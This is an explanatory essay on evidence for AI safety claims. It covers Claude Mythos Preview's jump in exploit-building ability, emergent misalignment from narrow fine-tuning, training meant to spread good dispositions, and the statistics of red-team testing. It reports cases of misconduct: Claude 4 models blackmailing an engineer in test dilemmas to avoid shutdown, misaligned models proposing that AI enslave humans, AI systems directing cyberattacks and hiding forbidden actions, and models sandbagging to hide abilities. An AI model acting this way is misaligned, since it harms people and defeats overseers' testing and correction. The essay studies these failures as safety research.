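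### Skills that Anthropic did not train for

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's own tests. They write that the company did not explicitly train the model to attack software, and that the skills "emerged" from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is emergence in the broad sense. It is not very mysterious, because a model that can repair a flaw in code already has many of the skills needed to exploit one.

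The improvement over Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was large. In one experiment, the models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, meaning working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the company repeated the experiment.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model independently. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model solved 73% of expert-level security puzzles. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the full 32-step attack on AISI's simulated company network, a task that would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

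Some of these tests recorded partial as well as complete success, and the two give different impressions of the jump:

| Measure | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed in the simulated attack | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Crashes caused in open-source programs, two mildest of five levels | 150–175 at the mildest, about 100 at the next | 595 at the two together |
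| Complete takeovers of those programs, the most severe level | 0 | 10 |

The partial measures improved by a factor of between one and four, while complete successes went from none to several. This is the pattern we would expect if Schaeffer and colleagues are right about scoring rules. The partial results also gave a warning that a count of complete attacks would have missed. *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May 2026, reports that Opus 4.6 had completed 28 of the 32 steps in its best attempt.

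AISI cautioned that its simulated network had no active defenders and that the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. But the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a better-funded attacker might have got further.

### Seven months ahead or a few weeks

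Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a cyber index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in the same season, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had estimated that Mythos Preview was only 0.75 months ahead on cyber tests and GPT-5.5 about 1.4 months ahead. Even the paper's 90th-percentile estimate for Mythos Preview, 2.6 months, falls below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval, so random error is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

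Part of the explanation is that the model had two versions. Some testers, including Microsoft, used an early checkpoint, which Epoch AI found to be very close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. In AISI's first report, for example, Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulated network, but the April version later completed it in three of ten attempts.

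The choice of benchmarks also mattered. The sceptical analysis's strongest evidence came from CyberGym, a benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is effectively saturated, because unclear instructions cause even very capable models to lose marks. If so, the two models could differ greatly in ability despite their similar scores. Two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, separated the models more clearly.

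Epoch AI's estimate is the better guide to the model that Anthropic's partners received, since it includes that version's results on tests where scores could still rise. But the estimate is imprecise. The intervals for the two models overlap, and a lead of 3 months would mean something very different from a lead of 13. Most of the benchmarks also measure how well a model builds exploits, which is only part of what an attacker has to do.

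### Building attacks and finding flaws

An attacker must first find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it. Mythos Preview clearly advanced exploit development, but the evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret.

At first sight, the jump looks just as dramatic. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws disclosed by 21 notable organisations and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that the total reached about 1,300 in June, roughly 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview.

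But Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If companies had spent that much on searches with older models, they might have found many of the same flaws. A start-up called AISLE reported that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, the new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

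Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. To settle the question, researchers would need to give old and new models the same budget and software. If the older models did nearly as well, much of the apparent jump would reflect poor elicitation of those models rather than a new ability.

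### The bend in Anthropic's own trend

Section 2.3.6 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report it published with the model, examines general ability. The company built its own version of Epoch AI's index, using about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It divided the trend for its own best models into an early and a late part and compared their slopes. Progress was 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the late part as in the early part, depending on which of three earlier models marked the break.

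That range is wide because very few models determine the late slope. When the break falls at Opus 4.6, the late part is a line between two models announced two months apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later, the same gain would have given half the slope.

The right date is debatable. *How good is Mythos?* objects that the trend uses other models' general release dates, and Mythos Preview had no general release. Using a later date would shrink its lead, while using 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began working with an early version, would add six weeks to it.

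The choice of benchmarks had a larger effect. *How good is Mythos?* put the model five to seven months ahead of trend on Anthropic's index, but only one to two months ahead on its reconstruction of the public index. Anthropic named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few could be used to estimate the model's score precisely.

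Anthropic wanted to know whether AI assistance had sped up its research, because its safety framework sets a threshold for that. It concluded that AI had not doubled the pace. After interviewing the staff involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research done without significant help from the models of the time. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company argued that faster individual work does not speed up research by the same factor, since experiments also need computing power. Outsiders cannot check the most direct evidence, because Anthropic keeps the details of the advances secret.

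Greater training scale is another possible cause. Some outside analysts suspect that Mythos Preview is larger than the Opus models, though Anthropic has not published its size. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises by about 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. Five months of progress is about 0.23 units, and e^(0.23/0.168) is about 4, so a model trained with four times the expected compute could appear five months ahead even if nothing else had changed. This estimate is rough because the figure of 0.168 comes from only three families of Llama models, and the true multiple could easily be 3 or 7.

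A trend over time assumes that compute grows at its usual pace. If a developer invests unusually heavily in compute, the resulting model can be far "ahead of trend" while still following a scaling law closely. The developer, who knows the compute in advance, would then have less reason than everyone else to be surprised.

### Did later models return to the trend?

One unusually strong model could mean that progress has sped up or that a single gain arrived early. Researchers can only distinguish between these by measuring later models.

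Early evidence suggested a one-time gain rather than an acceleration. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview and placed it about 1 point above the earlier trend, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. This difference would make sense if Mythos Preview owed its lead to its size and Opus 4.7 was a smaller model. But nine days was too short for any acceleration to show.

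Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, and Epoch AI judged it only modestly better on cyber tests. METR (2026) tested it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found results consistent with a "roughly on-trend" advance, but could not set an upper limit on the model's ability because the tasks were not hard enough.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a new simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but by autumn GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so a benchmark that had helped to distinguish the best models in June was saturated by September.

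General ability is harder to judge, because whether GPT-6 Astra was an advance depends on which tests an index uses. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that it scored 166 on Epoch AI's index at its launch, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. On the separate index in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it only tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and scored five points below Claude Fable 5.1.

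In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, where the previous high was 169. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that this is above the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra, but they call it "just one data point". Together, these results do not show a clear return to the old trend. They are consistent with either a faster pace since the spring or a series of uneven steps, and the false-alarm rate in Ho and colleagues' simulations is a reason not to choose between these explanations yet.

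### What the tests changed

Mythos Preview is a good example for critics of safety claims. Anthropic published no forecast of how large the jump would be. In March it had written that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". This was accurate, but anyone who expected the same of the next model would have been wrong within about a month. Anthropic staff were already using an early version of that model. A developer using the cyber trend to argue that a dangerous skill was still out of reach would have needed a margin of seven months, or 13 months at the top of Epoch AI's interval.

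Anthropic did, however, notice the jump before release. According to the company, early signs during training suggested that the model would be very capable, so it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use. Tests then revealed the cyber skills, and Anthropic limited access to partners who would use the model for defence, although its safety policy did not require this. The test results informed this decision, but it depended on the company's judgement, and another developer with the same results could have released the model.

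Testing before release also did less to protect Anthropic, because its staff had been using the model for six weeks before the announcement. The company acknowledges that it found some problems in its safety processes only after internal use had begun.

The restriction gave defenders limited time. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, matches the best closed models of about half a year earlier. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, in an offline experiment, built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes another open-weight model that equalled Mythos 5 on three simulated networks. Its developer published the weights in November, five months after Mythos 5 appeared, and nobody can withdraw them now.

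## Dispositions that spread beyond what was trained

Anthropic could limit access to Mythos Preview because tests had shown what it could do. A claim that a capable model will behave well depends on the model's dispositions, which can also change in ways nobody intended. The best-studied case is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow, flawed task makes it behave harmfully in unrelated situations.

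### An accidental discovery

Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues at Truthful AI, a research non-profit, found the effect while studying whether models can describe their own habits. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they first fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small dataset) to make risky choices. Afterwards the models described themselves as "bold", although the data never mentioned risk.

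The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for simple code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. When asked to rate the security of its code out of 100, the new version of GPT-4o answered 15, which was reasonable. It also rated its own alignment at 40, so the researchers investigated further. The model refused to give them a recipe for napalm, but it answered some harmless questions by proposing that AI should enslave humans or suggesting poisoning a husband the user was tired of.

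The model gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. In a talk, Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, described several variations that help to identify the cause:

| Training data | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Secure code | None |
| Insecure code that the user asks for, with a reason | Almost none |
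| Agreeing to harmful requests (a "jailbroken" model) | Almost none |
| Insecure code only when the prompt contains a trigger | Only when the trigger is present |
| Number sequences from a model told to be evil | Yes, if the question's format resembles the training data |

Training a model to write insecure code for users who asked for it had almost no wider effect, so the harm seems to have spread from the apparent intent to deceive the user. The model trained on unrequested insecure code still refused most harmful requests, which suggests that fine-tuning did more than remove its safety training.

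The experiments also showed how easily testers could miss the problem. One model misbehaved only when its prompt contained a trigger, so testers who left the trigger out would find nothing wrong. Even with a model that needed no trigger, a tester who read 20 independent answers at a 5.9% misalignment rate would see no misaligned answer about 30% of the time. The effect was very weak with 2,000 training examples instead of 6,000, so a smaller experiment would probably have missed it.

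Betley told Quanta Magazine that the misalignment was "a totally accidental finding". The behaviour was emergent in the broad sense and surprised the researchers, but Evans reported that misaligned answers increased gradually during fine-tuning, unlike the abrupt transitions in grokking.

### Reproducing the effect

The original effect was inconsistent across models. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed less of it than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini showed none unless the researchers asked for answers in the form of code. Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for a more consistent version by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that this worked in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families.

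*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, summarises the results of Turner and colleagues. Models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. Turner and colleagues also produced misalignment by changing a single weight matrix with a rank-1 adapter, which adds the product of two lists of numbers to the matrix. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, that means learning 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million, which makes the change much easier to analyse.

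Wang and colleagues reproduced the effect in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each area, they used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer, from any of the areas, caused broad misalignment, but fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

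The team also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a complete written answer, so this result suggests that the model already had some representation of general misbehaviour that training strengthened. Models without any safety training also became misaligned, so the effect does not depend on damage to that training.

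These experiments can be reproduced under controlled conditions, but most used artificial data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human mistakes and, after excluding training stages at which the model had become too incoherent, found that less than 1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test but became more likely to deceive users and remove safety checks. Realistic training may therefore spread bad behaviour in a subtler form than the better-known experiments showed.

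### Characters inside the model

To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates the activations x at one layer as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...

Each d is a feature's direction, and each f measures how strongly that feature is active. Most f values are zero for any given token. The dictionary had 2.1 million features, and the researchers selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers. They steered the model with each one by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

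The most powerful feature, called "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others involved sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned versions behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtraction almost completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but not that caused by bad legal information.

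Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to give dangerous advice, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data, and the model picks up the character's other habits too. Evans adds that a model could fit the data by being malicious only about code, but training on that data doesn't reward it for staying good elsewhere.

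A simplified calculation shows why intent would matter. Suppose the odds that a malicious character is speaking start at 1 to 1,000, and each flawed answer is twice as likely to come from a malicious character as from a helpful one. After 10 such answers the odds are about even, and after 20 they are about 1,000 to 1 that the character is malicious. If the user asked for insecure code, both characters would be about equally likely to provide it, so the odds would hardly change. Fine-tuning does not calculate these odds and changes a model more slowly, but the example matches the result for insecure code that users requested.

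Other researchers can test this explanation's predictions. Soligo and colleagues (2025) subtracted a model's average activations during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones. Adding the resulting direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it improved several misaligned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended the approach to four open-weight models. Steering individual features could produce misalignment rates of up to 62% or return misaligned models to nearly their original behaviour. The team also searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

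The villain persona is only part of the explanation. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that reactivating some of them can realign a model. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour caused little bad behaviour when suppressed in the original model.

A forum post, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, proposes a rival interpretation, in which fine-tuning removes a filter and lets the model talk more like a person. In the post's test, the insecure-code model and ordinary GPT-4o answered questions such as "What excites you the most?", and GPT-4o judged whether a human or an AI had written each answer. It judged the insecure-code model's answers far more likely to be human. Evans's jailbroken model counts against the simplest version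 of this idea, because it had lost its refusals without becoming broadly malicious. But a filter on tone or personality might differ from a filter on harmful requests, and both interpretations could be partly right.

### Warning signs and forecasts

A feature that causes misalignment might also help detect it early. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data and found that the toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the data was bad. Harmful answers appeared in their tests only at higher shares, 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model passed the main test but behaved deceptively in others.

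This is better evidence for detection than for prediction. The researchers found the feature by studying models that were already misaligned, and they compared separate models instead of forecasting what would happen later in one training run. They also checked whether someone without a misalignment test could have found the relevant features. When they ranked features by how much their activity had increased, using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. An investigator would then have had to recognise which of the 100 mattered.

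*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a forecast. The researchers recorded a model's activations on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and found that these could be used to predict how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. A developer might use this method to predict where a known kind of misalignment will be worst, but would still have to suspect in advance that the dataset was dangerous.

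*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) raises the question of whether the spread would still look surprising if we knew how the model represents different behaviours. People put insecure code and murder in different categories, but a model may represent them as similar. If researchers could measure this similarity before training, fewer combinations of trained and untrained behaviour would surprise them.

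### Reversing the change

The easiest intervention is further training. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that they had misaligned with insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples were enough to remove almost all its misaligned answers. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned, even though it had nothing to do with code. However, the model retrained on health advice was more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, and some other bad behaviours did not fully return to their original levels in either model.

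Developers can also try to keep misalignment narrow from the start. Soligo and colleagues (2026) looked for changes to the model that avoid broad misalignment by adding a fine-tuning penalty based on a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They argue that a model learns broad misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment, which supports Evans's point that ordinary fine-tuning does not train the model to keep the two apart.

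The quick recovery may be partly an artefact of answer length. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced both the misalignment and the rapid realignment, then traced most of the realignment to a difference in the length of the training answers. When the lengths were equalised and the meaning kept the same, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The paper found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of the effect. It does not show that length explains OpenAI's result, but anyone who repeats that experiment should control for length.

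### What the tests count as misalignment

*An Emergent Mirage* is one of several 2026 papers that accept that the effect occurs but question how researchers measure it. Researchers usually have another AI model score each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and alignment. In one version, an answer counts as misaligned if it scores above 50 for coherence and below 30 for alignment. Thresholds like these can hide gradual changes, as exact-match scoring does for abilities.

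*Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, tested fine-tuning on data with no malicious content. After training on unusual aesthetic preferences, a model gave misaligned answers in 54 of 918 coherent responses (5.9%). After training on a taste for toilet humour and similar subjects, it did so in 47 of 1,039 (4.5%). An earlier study had found a rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. Low rates like these therefore cannot show that a model has learned malice from its data, because they could reflect a more general disturbance that any strange dataset causes.

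In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models trained respectively on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers in 27%, 35% and 27% of 1,344 responses each. The paper also compared the probabilities each model assigned to a fixed misaligned answer and its aligned counterpart, a measure that needs no threshold. Fine-tuning raised the relative probability of the misaligned answer in nine of ten held-out pairs for all three models. The medical model had generated those answers, so the shift in the other two suggests that different kinds of bad advice have a common effect.

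In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) propose measuring eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately. They tested eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently. They also warn that a single rate can fail to distinguish misalignment from a loss of ability. Separate measures matter because a team cannot reliably predict or reverse a disposition using a measure that combines several.

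### Whether good behaviour spreads too

OpenAI's retraining suggests that good behaviour can spread too, but its model was returning to an earlier state. Developers need good dispositions to extend to situations that training did not cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using fictional dilemmas in which Claude acts as an agent and can achieve its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. In such dilemmas, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

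The researchers concluded that safety training had left a gap because it consisted mostly of ordinary conversations in which the model had no tools. In unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, perhaps from science fiction. Consistent with this, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and averaged its rate of misbehaviour over three tests:

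| Additional training | Approximate size (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone had surprisingly little effect, even though they closely resembled the tests. Explanations helped much more. The advice dataset worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth of the text, although the model in it only advises a user and never has to act. The dataset's quality depended heavily on a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, where Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step,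 the rate was 19%.

The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misalignment on such checks. Kutasov and colleagues consider this training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

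In another method, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, without any examples of Claude answering anyone. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In separate experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values because they had earlier trained on documents describing different principles. A developer therefore cannot tell from the fine-tuning examples alone which disposition those examples will produce.

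These results are the best evidence that alignment training can carry over to new situations, but how far it carried over is debatable. The advice dataset differed from the tests in form, but many of its users faced a similar choice about whether to break rules or evade oversight to reach a reasonable goal. The experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating, and they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations outside their tests.

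Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, was less hopeful. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

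The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the obvious method, training on examples close to the test, fails in much the way Lindsey describes, and that a few other methods do better. Those methods are worth trying on new models, but their success is a poor reason to assume that a good disposition has spread to a situation nobody has checked.

### Two readings of the discovery

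Critics of safety claims emphasise that emergent misalignment was found by accident. Companies and researchers were already fine-tuning models on specialised data, and the team that found it was looking for something else. A later experiment suggests that screening the data for harmful content would not be enough. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Evans for a podcast, describes how his team added 90 harmless biographical facts to a model's training data, such as a favourite soup or composer. No single fact would have alarmed an auditor, but the facts were true of Adolf Hitler, and the model began to identify as him.

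Betley and colleagues published their result in February 2025. By June, other teams had reproduced it in smaller models and new subjects, found internal features that strengthen or suppress it, and reversed it with more training. Researchers who think emergent behaviour can be studied point to this progress, which was rapid for a behaviour nobody had designed and is hard to reconcile with the claim that such behaviour can't be investigated.

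The speed depended on conditions that a hidden disposition might not meet. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew which behaviour to look for, that an AI judge could easily recognise it, and that the fine-tuning that caused it was brief. Lindsey's team now works on misalignment that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their steps. Evans ended his 2025 talk by asking whether researchers could predict such behaviours instead of discovering them by accident. So far, researchers have mostly learned to predict where misalignment will appear once they know a dataset causes it.

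## What a safety claim can rest on when surprises are expected

Developers cannot yet predict every ability or disposition a new model will have, so their safety claims have to allow for surprises. Much of their evidence comes from red teams trying and failing to make a model do something dangerous. As Barnett and Thiergart argue, such a failure does not establish an upper limit on what the model can do. Developers can use statistics to interpret the failure more precisely, but the resulting claim is narrower than "the model cannot do this".

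### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If that chance is at most 5%, a tester who sees n failures can exclude a success rate of p or more at 95% confidence. Solving for n gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p when p is small.

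For p = 1%, this is −2.996/−0.01005 = 298.1, so the tester needs 299 clean trials. For p = one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same formula to safety benchmarks, including AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts:

| True rate of harmful answers | Clean trials needed to exclude it | Chance that 520 trials find nothing |
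|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 95% |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 99.95% |

A clean result on AdvBench is therefore strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% but almost no evidence against a rate of one in a million. The lower rate still matters, because a billion queries a day would produce a thousand failures. Kaur concludes that benchmarks work well for common harms, but that developers should look for other kinds of evidence about the rarest ones instead of building larger benchmarks.

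"95% confidence" means that a model with a rate of p would pass the test at most one time in 20. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance the rate is below p. After a clean test, the probability that the model has the ability also depends on how probable it was beforehand.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) turns this reasoning into a formal test. The tester chooses a threshold success rate, then checks whether the results justify concluding that the model's true rate is below it. The test also allows for occasional successes. To exclude a rate of 1%, for example, the tester needs 473 trials if the model succeeds once, instead of 299 if it never does.

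The paper adds sequential testing and a correction for testing many abilities at once. In sequential testing, the tester checks the evidence as it accumulates and stops once it is sufficient, which reduces the number of trials by up to 40% on average when the ability is absent. The correction is needed because errors accumulate across tests. If a model is exactly at the threshold on 20 abilities, independent tests at 95% confidence have a 64% chance of wrongly clearing at least one. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by 20. For a 1% threshold, this raises the number of clean trials required for each ability from 299 to 597.

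Bukkapatnam and Karuturi then applied their methods to published results and found that several widely cited reports of a model lacking a dangerous ability were based on too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

### Four assumptions behind the bound

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, but testers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of only 0.1, 299 prompts are equivalent to about 157 independent ones, and the lowest failure rate that a clean result excludes rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

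Repeating the same prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model by sampling five responses to each of 328 prompts, and reported that four prompts produced a harmful response. One of those four disrupted the model in about half of its responses. The 1,640 responses were therefore not independent trials, and Kaur notes that nobody can calculate the share of harmful responses from the published figures.

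Test prompts must also represent the prompts the model will receive in use. A clean result on one set of tasks sets no limit on failures on other tasks unless the two are linked in some way. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski) studies when such a link exists, and shows that the number of tests needed across several environments depends on a statistical measure of how much the environments differ. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But most of those users were not attackers, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.

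A safety claim also assumes that testing elicited the model's full abilities. A thousand failures with a poor method are little evidence of what a better method would achieve, as GPT-4 Turbo's improvement with better tools showed. Kaur recommends measuring how well the method works by trying it on a model known to have the ability. Suppose a red team's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would then cut the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine (0.9/0.1). If a fixed set of prompts elicits harm from an unsafe model once in 1,000 attempts, and from an acceptable model half as often, it would take about 4,400 clean results to cut the odds by the same factor.

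However, a campaign's failure can be weak evidence of safety even if the campaign usually succeeds against unsafe models. If it also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5. When an expert adapts each prompt to the previous reply, the whole campaign counts as a single trial, however many prompts it contains.

The assumptions would fail most seriously if a model underperformed on purpose. If a model recognises a test and hides an ability throughout, all its failures have the same cause, and 3 million of them may provide no more evidence than one. Comparing it with a control model that does not hide its abilities would not reveal the problem. More trials would not solve it either, so a developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as test results after further training that brings out the hidden ability.

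### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A yes-or-no result doesn't show how close a model came to answering a request it refused. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, recover some of this information by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it will show the unwanted behaviour. Most of the danger comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities, so the team studied how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases.

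Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −ln Q(n) tends to fall as a power law in n. They fitted the law to the ten riskiest queries in a small test, then used it to extrapolate to a larger number of queries. The method resembles the PassUntil forecasts of coding ability, except that the number of queries grows while the model stays the same.

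With invented numbers, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of success and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The value of −ln Q has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each tenfold increase, the forecasts are:

| Number of queries | Forecast chance of success for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
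| 1 million | 6.5% |

A tester who sampled one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failure.

To test the method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all combinations of models and test sizes, the figure was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

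Most forecasts were within a factor of ten, but some missed by much more, and the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so a large factor could still mean a small absolute error. In a more realistic experiment, the team sampled complete answers and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

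This improves on counting failures because it can help predict a behaviour that nobody has yet seen in a test. But the experiments covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's replies. Their method also requires someone to name the behaviour first, and it applies only to the model they tested.

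### Margins for the next model

Further training can give a model new abilities, so a developer can test it at regular intervals of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms and methods. The size of the interval limits how long a new ability can go unnoticed.

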